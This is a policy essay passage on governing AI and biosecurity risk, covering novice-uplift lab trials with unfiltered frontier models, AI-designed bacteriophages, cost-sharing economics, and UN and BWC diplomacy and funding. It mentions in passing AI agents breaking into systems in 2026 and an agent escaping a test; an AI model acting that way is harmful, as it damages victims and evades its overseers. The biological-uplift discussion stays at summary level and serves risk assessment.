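Delegations use the same lack of knowledge to argue both for waiting and for acting. In September 2026 Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that governments cannot govern technology they do not understand. Two days earlier, the leaders behind the Norwegian-Finnish call had drawn the opposite conclusion and asked for mandatory testing of frontier models before deployment. In the 2018 dispute over gene drives, campaigners treated the lack of data as grounds for a moratorium, which would have ruled out the trials that could produce the data. Both positions are coherent, but they differ on whether acting too early would be worse than acting too late, and more evidence may not settle that disagreement.

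Governments seem to accept weaker evidence for measures they control themselves, and Britain and the United States both acted without waiting for an attack. Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026, saying that AI systems "could lower barriers to harmful activity", according to the text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The United States opposes global rules on AI, but by November it had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA to deter bioterrorism, according to a *Science* headline listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

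### The trial with 153 novices

Biology is a good test case because researchers have tried to measure part of the danger directly. By early 2025, AI models were outscoring specialists on written virology tests, and many people feared that the models would help untrained users make a virus. Active Site, an American non-profit, tested this in a laboratory that summer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

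Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The tasks modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters. The participants were not taught the techniques and had to work out which materials they needed.

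Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The group with models did better at growing human cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%) and generally got further through each procedure. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

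Too few participants succeeded for the trial to rule out that AI helps novices. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but only nine people did in total. That left about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from roughly 7% to 12%. The trial is better evidence against a very large effect, since its estimate for a typical task makes an effect larger than 2.6-fold unlikely.

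The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, could work only during the sessions, and had to stop after eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

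Their evidence also went out of date quickly. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, noted that companies released four new frontier models while it ran. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. A government that waited for this kind of proof would always be judging models that companies had already replaced. The co-author therefore recommended running such trials about twice a year, and building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Sella Nevo of RAND, an American research organisation, similarly told Hindustan Times in *Silicon meets DNA* that "the window for building preventive infrastructure is open now".

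The METR proposal assumes that a company can correct a mistake. If a trial reveals a danger in a model that runs on the company's own computers, the company can tighten its safeguards. It can't reliably do this once it has released a model's weights, so the case for acting on incomplete evidence is stronger for open-weight models.

### Newer results on what AI adds

AI models clearly help novices on tasks that need only a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people difficult biology problems and found that those with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible, although the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them.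 Together with the laboratory trial, these results suggest that models can answer questions about biology more easily than they can help a beginner do laboratory work.

One explanation is tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only by practice, which better models would do little to provide. A new analysis of the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 6 November 2026), points to bad advice as well. One task began with choosing the right pieces of DNA, which requires no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones. Only 29 went on to use a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded.

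Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. A laboratory trial of novices using these newer models might therefore find a larger effect, but none appears to have been published. Some of the people who chose the wrong pieces might have failed later anyway for lack of practice.

Automation could reduce the need for practice. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built a laboratory in which AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments. Turner (2026) wrote in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that this could widen access to useful research but also lower the barriers to dangerous work. However, people built and supplied the laboratory and sometimes had to deal with broken equipment. Its designers also did not test whether a novice could do anything dangerous with it.

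### Viruses designed with AI

Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps beginners follow known methods. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (*Science*, August 2026), King, Driscoll and colleagues tested whether experts could use AI to design viruses not found in nature. They used Evo 1 and Evo 2, models that learn patterns from DNA much as chatbots learn them from text, to write thousands of possible genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. They made nearly 300 of these genomes in the laboratory, and 16 worked.

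Doctors might one day use mixtures of the new viruses against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. One such mixture overcame two strains of bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus on which King and colleagues based their designs, while a comparable mixture of natural viruses did not.

The study shows that AI can compose a complete, working viral genome, but not that the same method would produce a virus dangerous to people. King and colleagues are specialists, and they started from a well-studied natural virus with only 11 genes and a harmless strain of bacteria. About 95% of the designs they made failed. Evo 2's developers had also excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data, and they report that this prevents the model from designing such viruses. Other developers may not take the same precaution.

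Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University wrote in a commentary on the study that the ability to compose viral genomes with AI now exists, but "the governance to safely steer it does not". They said nobody should use such methods to generate viruses that infect people, animals or plants, according to CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*. They also want developers to leave sensitive viral sequences out of training data.

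Neither study measures the probability of an attack, which also depends on whether anyone wants to carry one out, can get the materials and can release the result. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra says it is "really hard to test the end-to-end risk", so researchers rely on snapshots of particular steps. No delegation seems to have cited either study at a BWC meeting. Governments could cite the failure of most novices to argue that controls are premature, or the 16 viruses to argue for controls, but either argument would go beyond what the studies show.

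The novice trial changed some expert opinions. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records. The median prediction was that 27% of the novices with AI models would succeed, about five times the true figure. Three months later, 65 of the respondents answered again after learning the result. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, deliberate or accidental, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The median would be 0.7% if a later trial found that models made novices five times as likely to succeed.

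They disagreed much more about the basic level of risk. In the first survey, a quarter of the estimates were at or below 0.005% and another quarter were at or above 1%, 200 times as high. The range narrowed after they saw the trial result and one another's forecasts, but governments have no comparable way to reach a shared estimate.

### When a state does too little

A government that trusts one of these estimates may still have good reasons not to act on it. Suppose an outbreak would cost the world $1 trillion, and a prevention programme costing $100 million a year would halve its yearly probability from 0.2% to 0.1%. The expected benefit to the world is 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year, which is ten times the cost. (The 0.2% is the forecasters' revised median, and the other numbers are only illustrative.)

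Suppose a state with 1% of the world's population would suffer 1% of the damage. Its share of the benefit would be $10 million a year. If it had to pay for the whole programme, it would lose $90 million a year, so refusing would be rational even though the world would gain $900 million.

Let *B* be a programme's benefit to the world, *C* its cost and *s* the state's share of the benefit. The programme is worthwhile for the world if *B* is greater than *C*, but worthwhile for the state acting alone only if *sB* is greater than *C*. A state with a 1% share would therefore not pay alone for a programme worth between 1 and 100 times its cost, unless it had some other reason to.

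| Arrangement | Cost to the state | Benefit to the state | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state with a 1% share pays for everything | $100 million | $10 million | −$90 million |
| A state with a 25% share pays for everything | $100 million | $250 million | +$150 million |
| All states pay according to their shares, including one with 1% | $1 million | $10 million | +$9 million |
| The others pay for everything, and a state with 1% stays out | Nothing | $10 million | +$10 million |

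Sharing the cost turns a loss of $90 million into a gain of $9 million. But the state would gain even more if the others paid without it, and every other state has the same incentive to stay out. States can weaken this incentive by agreeing to go ahead with the programme only if enough of them join, since a state that refuses might then lose the whole benefit. That threat is not very convincing with almost 200 states, because few would believe that one small state's refusal could stop the programme.

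A smaller group can sometimes solve the problem. In this example, states that together receive more than 10% of the benefit could pay the full $100 million and still come out ahead. This is another argument for coalitions of willing states, besides speed.

Governments often do more than the example implies because prevention also has benefits at home. A laboratory network that could detect an engineered virus would also detect influenza, and if detecting influenza were worth more than $90 million a year to the state, the state would pay for the network without help from others. Other measures, such as compulsory screening of DNA orders, are harder to justify nationally because they give a country little extra protection until other countries adopt them too.

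Britain has slightly less than 1% of the world's people, and its AI Biosecurity Lab is meant to help other countries too. The government is contributing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have together promised up to £200 million, mainly in computing and model credits, access and technical support. The companies' contributions probably cost them less than the stated value. Britain also expects the lab to help its life sciences industry and give the country a leading position in the field. These shared costs and domestic benefits make the lab easier to justify than the programme in the example.

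Similar incentives have slowed action on climate change. Sekeris (2015) argued in Project Syndicate that countries' failure to protect the climate does not mean their leaders are irrational. Disputed evidence makes the problem worse for engineered pandemics. If the yearly risk were 0.005%, halving it would be worth only $25 million to the world, so spending $100 million to do so would not be worthwhile. If the risk were 1%, halving it would be worth $5 billion, but a state that receives 1% of the benefit would gain only $50 million and would still refuse to pay the $100 million alone. A government can therefore cite the low estimates to justify doing nothing, even though it would also have refused to pay if it had accepted the high ones.

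### The tragedy of the uncommons

The example assumes that governments weigh small probabilities correctly. Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, argued that they tend to neglect rare catastrophes for other reasons too. In the "tragedy of the commons", people overuse a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each gains from taking more while all bear the damage. Societies can learn from experience and agree on limits. Wiener (2016) used the title of his paper, *The tragedy of the uncommons*, to describe disasters so rare and so large that societies can't learn this way.

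Wiener identified three main causes of neglect. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can remember an example, so they neglect disasters that have never happened. They also become numb to very large numbers of victims and may feel more for one identifiable person than for a million strangers. The threat of punishment is a weak deterrent because a catastrophe could destroy the courts and governments that would hold anyone responsible, or do far more damage than the culprits could pay for.

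Wiener expected the public to worry less than experts do about rare catastrophes, the reverse of what often happens with familiar dangers such as plane crashes. This would help explain why scientists had to bring mirror life to governments' attention, and why a politician may win few votes by preparing for it.

He also argued that the best case for acting early is that some disasters would leave no chance to try again. Uncertainty alone is a weak reason, because governments are uncertain about most things and can often try a policy, watch the results and correct it. On his view, a government should give more weight to whether it could recover from being wrong than to how strong the evidence is.

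Wiener's argument fits engineered biology better than it now fits AI. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were survivable and memorable, so they gave governments some experience to learn from. Governments have no comparable experience with engineered biology, because no pandemic is known to have been engineered and the origin of COVID-19 remains in dispute. This difference is probably one reason AI has attracted more diplomatic attention, although a much larger loss of control over AI would still be unprecedented.

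Governments can't tell from the argument which precautions to choose, and the number of imaginable disasters is unlimited. Wiener warned that a badly chosen precaution could increase another danger, possibly a catastrophic one. He wanted governments to compare the risks a precaution would reduce with those it would increase before acting. A broad ban on designing viral genomes, for example, would also stop research into treatments for resistant bacteria.

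### Whether catastrophic risks distract from present harms

Some critics think governments already give hypothetical catastrophes too much attention. In their 2023 reply to the pause letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their colleagues wrote that the harms of AI are "real and present" and "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". Kamala Harris, then US vice president, made part of this argument in a London speech during the Bletchley summit. She described an older man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" But she wanted governments to deal with the full range of risks, including the larger dangers.

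The usual reply is that people can worry about both AI's existential risks and its immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that presented AI's risks in different ways to more than 10,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, then measured what worried them. Even after reading dramatic warnings, participants remained very concerned about present problems such as bias and misinformation.

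This is good evidence against the claim that hearing about extinction makes the public care less about discrimination, but weaker evidence about diplomacy. A person can take on a new worry without dropping an old one, but the Global Dialogue meets for at most two days a year, so time spent on loss of control leaves less for other topics. The experiments also measured immediate reactions in two rich countries, while much of the pressure to put present needs first at the UN comes from developing countries. No one appears to have tested whether catastrophic risks crowd out other issues in governments' agendas or budgets, though the Scientific Panel's first report and the Paris and New Delhi summits emphasized development and access, which does not suggest that catastrophic risks have taken over.

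How much the two sets of concerns compete also depends on the measure. Independent testing and incident reports can reveal discriminatory AI systems as well as dangerous ones, and a public health laboratory can deal with cholera as well as an engineered virus. But a ban on helping anyone design a pathogen would do nothing for a patient wrongly refused care, and a law against biased algorithms would not stop an AI agent from escaping a test. Negotiators have to decide which of these narrower measures to take up first.

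## Development priorities, money and staff

Many developing countries want to start with measures that would give them access to AI. Developing countries hold a majority in the General Assembly, so their priorities shape what it does about AI. Some also want stronger controls, because they buy AI systems that they cannot check themselves. Carrying out whatever states agree on depends on a UN that is short of cash and on treaty secretariats, some of which are tiny.

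### Why access often comes first

Delegates at the opening of the Assembly's Second Committee general debate in 2026 cited a yearly shortfall of more than $4 trillion in funding for the Sustainable Development Goals and over 800 million people in poverty, according to the United Nations' *Second Committee*. A government facing those problems has good reason to consider what AI could do for its clinics and schools before whether a future model might escape control. Most governments also have no domestic frontier AI developer to regulate.

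Developing countries founded the Group of 77 (G77) in 1964. It has 134 members and negotiates as a bloc on economic questions, usually together with China. In the G77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2026), foreign ministers called for a "just and equitable international economic order" and wanted the UN to advance peace and security, human rights and development "in a balanced manner". Diplomats usually ask for balance when they think development is getting too little attention. The group's leaders had also rejected "technological monopolies" at a 2023 summit on science and technology in Havana.

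Individual states have made the same point from experience. In December 2025 the Assembly reviewed the twenty years since the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference on the internet and development. Lesotho's delegate said that mobile networks covered more than 95% of her mountainous country and that it hoped to attract data centres with its cold climate. But she feared an emerging divide in AI and data in which "smaller nations risk being sidelined", the United Nations reported. Iran raised concerns at the closing session about the development side of the review and how states had negotiated it, according to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session*.

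### The fear that safety rules would protect the leaders

Some governments suspect that rules presented as safety measures would preserve the lead of countries that already have advanced AI. They have a precedent in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear powers and requires its other parties to forgo nuclear weapons. India has always refused to join because it considers the treaty discriminatory.

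In a more recent example involving AI itself, the Biden administration issued export rules in January 2025 that would have let 18 American allies buy advanced AI chips freely while limiting how many most other countries could import. It justified the limits on national security grounds, including the danger that hostile groups would misuse powerful models. The Trump administration withdrew the rules in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. Although the rules were American rather than multilateral, they showed governments how a country could use a security argument to decide who gets the technology.

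Safety rules could have a similar effect without mentioning any country. Large companies can pay for months of testing and a licensing department, but a new developer in Nairobi or São Paulo may not be able to. Restrictions on open-weight models would also remove the cheapest way for universities and businesses in poorer countries to run and adapt advanced AI.

The strength of this objection depends on the rule. Mandatory tests for only the most capable models would, for now, fall almost entirely on American and Chinese companies, so they would hold back few developers elsewhere. A fixed threshold could cover more of them later, as the computing power needed for a given capability becomes cheaper. The objection is much stronger against restrictions on open models, because the countries that lose access may have had no part in creating the danger. Importing countries make a related complaint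 about controls on biological equipment under the BWC.

### Why small states may want controls

Barbados also buys technology that others design, but has drawn a different conclusion. At the Bridgetown summit, Mia Mottley complained that small states often get no say in rules that apply to them, according to allAfrica. She wanted more influence over the rules, not fewer rules. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and is unlikely to train a frontier model, so limits on training would hardly restrict it. But an AI agent that broke into one of its banks could seriously damage its economy.

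A small government cannot easily tell how likely that is. A safety test in London or San Francisco may not help much, because models behave differently in different languages. The UN's Scientific Panel published a brief on building AI capacity the day before the summit. allAfrica reported that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. The Panel therefore sees value in countries testing systems in their own languages. Vukosi Marivate, a Panel member from the University of Pretoria, said that more than 1,000 languages already had the basis for catching up, according to Berliner Zeitung.

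Local testing would serve both safety and development. A health ministry that finds a chatbot giving dangerous advice in a local language has identified a safety problem and one reason its citizens benefit less from AI than English speakers do. Such testing requires trained staff, computing power and access to the model, which are much the same things that developing countries request as capacity-building.

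Mottley's demand for a "kill switch" as a condition of sale is harder to meet, because a company could decide not to sell to a market as small as Barbados. Caribbean governments would have more bargaining power if they set the condition together, and more still if larger buyers adopted it. Small states therefore have a reason to want common international rules even when they do not expect to write them.

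Other developing countries have reached similar conclusions. Kenya and South Africa were among the first to sign the Norwegian-Finnish call for mandatory testing, so concern about severe risk is not limited to rich countries.

### The Second Committee's vote on Russia's draft

In November 2026 Russia tried to turn the demand for access into a resolution. It submitted a 13-point draft to the Second Committee, with a title that presented it as support for the work of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it.

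The draft affirmed the UN's central role in discussions of non-military AI. According to RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency, it was meant to take stock of the first year of the Panel and the Dialogue, and it stressed technology transfer, digital sovereignty, and cultural and linguistic diversity. It also called for wider access for developing countries and opposed letting a few companies and states monopolise AI. CNews reported that another clause required respect for human rights throughout the life of AI systems. None of the provisions that Russian officials highlighted dealt with loss of control over AI or with AI helping people who seek biological weapons.

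The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relays the UN's press release of 25 November. Russian officials counted 42 abstentions. TASS reported that Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar were among the states in favour. Sputnik published the result before midnight in New York on 24 November, although EconoTimes dates the vote to the 25th.

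Delegations gave quite different reasons for their positions.

| Delegation | Vote | Reason or concern |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | The draft favoured particular technologies and approaches |
| European Union (Ireland speaking) | Against | It departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate digital policy process before substantive talks had begun |
| United Kingdom | Against | The vote showed that the text lacked consensus |
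| Canada, Australia and New Zealand | Against | Their objections were mainly procedural |
| Mexico | In favour | States should respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the two bodies |
| Zambia | Abstained | Poorer countries had no secured funds to take part meaningfully in the next Dialogue |

The American objection was probably about open-source AI. According to RAPSI, Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, said other states had complained that the draft gave open-source AI too much attention. They had also accused Russia of creating a parallel negotiation and of quoting selectively from the summary by the Dialogue's co-chairs. States do not negotiate that summary, so copying parts of it into a resolution would turn one account of a discussion into something governments had formally endorsed.

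Chumakov said Russia had removed the most problematic passages and had not wanted to split the consensus on AI. He attributed the remaining opposition to Western reluctance to have the text address help for developing countries and concern about concentrated power. Cuba supported the general aim and said developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating AI, using it and setting its rules.

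Both explanations are partly right. The EU had a real procedural concern, because states will review the Global Digital Compact in 2027 and a resolution adopted beforehand could skew those talks. But the American objection went beyond procedure. Technology transfer and open-source development affect the commercial interests of states whose companies own the technology, though China has such companies too and still voted in favour. According to *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026), China had issued a "Xiong'an Vision" in October that called for UN-centred rules and more open-source cooperation for developing countries.

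Some Western states also routinely object to development texts, so it helps to compare the AI vote with others. At the same meeting, the committee approved a draft on trade by 134 votes to 3 and one on sand and dust storms by 179 to 3. The United States opposed both. A year earlier, only Argentina and the United States had voted against the committee's text on information technology for development, according to a United Nations (2025) voting record. The 57 votes against Russia's AI draft were therefore unusual, and many came from governments that normally support resolutions on technology for poorer countries.

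Developing countries did not unite behind the draft either. Even if every vote in favour came from a member of the G77, 55 of the group's 134 members did not vote for it. Paraguay voted against. Some of the others may have agreed with most of the text but disliked its sponsor or wanted to protect the consensus that had created the Panel. When the Assembly set up the Panel in August 2025, Denmark said on behalf of the EU that the agreement "sends a strong signal to the world", according to the United Nations. The EU voted against a text named after the same bodies fifteen months later.

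The draft goes to the full General Assembly in December 2026. The same 193 states sit on both the committee and the Assembly, so such drafts rarely fail. Adoption would give Russia and its supporters agreed language to cite in the 2027 review, but could not oblige an American or European company to transfer anything.

### The fund for AI capacity

Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building to help pay for what developing countries are demanding. The idea goes back to his High-level Advisory Body's 2024 report. According to Berliner Zeitung, the fund aims to raise about $3 billion in initial pledges. No government or company appears to have made a firm pledge by the end of November 2026.

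Three billion dollars is less than a thousandth of the yearly funding shortfall for the development goals, but it is close to the UN's whole regular budget for 2026. Governments that already pay late for the UN's existing work will find it hard to justify that sum. AI companies could afford to contribute and would gain future customers, but a fund that relied on them might favour training people to use their products over building the ability to test those products independently.

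Even a successful fund would take time to reduce the gap in oversight, because it takes years to train people who can evaluate an advanced model, and private companies can then offer them much higher salaries. In the meantime, the UN is linking existing institutions. In Bridgetown, Guterres pointed to a network of 27 centres of expertise in five regions. Its value for safety will depend on whether the centres can access the models that governments are buying.

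### The UN's shortage of cash

Compulsory contributions from member states fund the UN's regular budget, which pays for most of the secretariat. At the end of 2025 member states owed a record $1.57 billion, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee (Administrative and Budgetary) Approves Five Texts* (2026). The United States, whose assessed share is 22%, owes most of this. Guterres warned early in 2026 that the organisation could run out of cash as soon as July. By 25 March, 95 states had paid in full, up from 85 by the end of March the year before.

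One of the UN's own rules makes the shortage worse. If the UN spends less than its budget, it must credit the difference against member states' future bills, even if that money arrived too late to use or never arrived. Suppose the budget is $100 and states pay only $80 on time, so the UN spends $80. It must still deduct the other $20 from later bills.

Guterres asked states to suspend these credits. The Fifth Committee discussed his proposal for five weeks in early 2026 and deferred it to its session in May and June. The EU and Japan regretted the delay. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, said that documents and answers to members' questions had come too late. It said the real solution was for every state to pay in full, on time and without conditions.

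States approved a UN budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, about 7% less than the $3.72 billion for 2025 listed in the United Nations' *General Assembly* news summary. Guterres had proposed cutting the budget by 15% and staff by nearly 19%. The UN's controller said 2,900 positions would be cut around the new year, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves $3.45 Billion Proposed Budget for 2026*. The American delegate praised the reduction of a "bloated bureaucracy" and wanted the UN to concentrate on its core mandates.

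The United States has influence over the UN budget that it lacks in other Assembly votes. It could not stop the appointment of the Scientific Panel's members in February 2026, but the Fifth Committee usually settles budgets by consensus, and any contributor can slow the UN's work by withholding payments, without having to win a vote. The shortage is not specific to AI, but new work is especially vulnerable because it has no established staff or budget.

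### Who pays for the AI bodies

The Panel and the Dialogue rely heavily on voluntary contributions and existing UN staff. This made them easier to create, since states that doubted their value did not have to accept a large new bill, but the secretariat has to keep raising money for them. Donors can choose what to fund, so a government interested in child safety might pay for a brief on that subject while nobody pays for one on biological misuse.

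The Panel's task is to review research, which costs far less than testing models. The British government gave the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute an initial £100 million, and the institute hires its own researchers to examine advanced systems. A UN body with the right to inspect models would need similar funding and staff.

Zambia's abstention shows how the funding arrangement can affect who takes part. The Dialogue is open to every member state, but somebody has to pay for flights, hotels and specialists' time. If organisers find that money only shortly before a meeting, officials from poorer countries may attend without enough time to study the documents first.

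### Four people for the biological weapons ban

The BWC has even fewer resources. Its secretariat has four staff, who prepare the meetings, collect states' annual declarations, help governments write national laws and encourage the remaining countries to join. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the convention's annual budget at $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. Costs have risen since then because the parties have held more meetings.

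In the same year, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague had about €70 million and nearly 500 staff, more than fifty times the money and over a hundred times the people. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, its inspectors visited about 240 industrial sites a year. They also watched states destroy more than 70,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, which they finished doing in 2023. The organisation has laboratories, a training programme and teams that can investigate an alleged attack.

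Much of this difference comes from what states decided each body should do. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires declarations and inspections, so its parties had to pay for staff to check the declarations and carry out the inspections. The BWC's parties never agreed on a verification system, so even if they gave the secretariat €70 million, its staff would have no right to enter a laboratory. Lack of money is therefore not the main reason nobody verifies the biological ban.

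The secretariat's small staff limits the work that states have already agreed on. Four people cannot examine declarations from 188 parties in depth, follow developments in synthetic biology and advise dozens of governments on their laws. The two mechanisms that the Working Group has been negotiating would add expert meetings, reports and assistance projects. Without more staff, the secretariat would have to take time from its present work to support them.

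The treaty's finances are also fragile. The parties share the basic costs. By 2018, late payments had put their meetings at risk, so they created a reserve fund. The EU and individual governments pay for additional projects, such as regional workshops, but only for limited periods, which makes it hard to keep experienced staff or plan a ten-year programme.

Even a large inspectorate has limits. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and the OPCW's investigators later concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons after that date, but they could not punish the government. Biological inspections might also give less certainty than chemical ones for the same money, because the same small laboratory can serve peaceful and hostile purposes. The chemical regime is good evidence that staff and funds make it possible to check regularly whether states are obeying a ban, but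 not that a BWC organisation with the same budget would work equally well.

### Too many meetings for a small mission

Governments also need staff to follow the negotiations. In the second half of November 2026, a country that wanted to follow AI diplomacy had to cover the CCW review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November and the Bridgetown summit on 23 November. The Security Council's debate on technology and the Second Committee's vote on Russia's draft then took place on the same day in New York. The last session of the BWC Working Group was to begin in Geneva two weeks later.

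A large foreign ministry can send different specialists to each forum. A small mission may have a handful of diplomats for everything the UN does, including wars, human rights and the budget, and some small states have no mission in Geneva at all. Even one committee can bring a heavy workload. A careful delegate to the Second Committee would have needed instructions from home on 25 texts. The committee's meeting on the AI draft dealt with 13 of them, 12 by recorded vote, and the UN had reported action on the other 12 on 24 November, nine by vote, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026).

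Voting records sometimes show signs of understaffing. After the 2025 vote on information technology for development, Micronesia, Nepal and Serbia told the UN that they had meant to vote in favour. Having nobody in the room is one obvious reason, among many, that a delegation might miss a vote. Delegations usually draft the details in informal consultations, which are often held in English without interpretation, several at a time. A country that cannot attend may not see a compromise until it is too late to change it.

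Small states reduce the burden by working through groups. The G77 or a regional bloc can divide up the meetings, share drafts and speak for all its members. But the common position may leave out a country's own concern, particularly when members disagree as much as they did over Russia's draft. Donors can also pay for delegates to travel, as a sponsorship programme does for BWC meetings, though this helps less if the same official has to cover five other subjects at home.

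New forums can therefore make the problem worse even when they are meant to include more countries, because each one takes up some of their diplomats' time. The UN can ease this a little by holding meetings back to back and sending out documents early. The 2027 Dialogue will be easier for many countries to attend because it will be in New York, where almost every member state has a mission. But few of those missions employ an AI specialist, so unless donors pay for experts to travel, many countries will have to rely on a diplomat who also covers other subjects.
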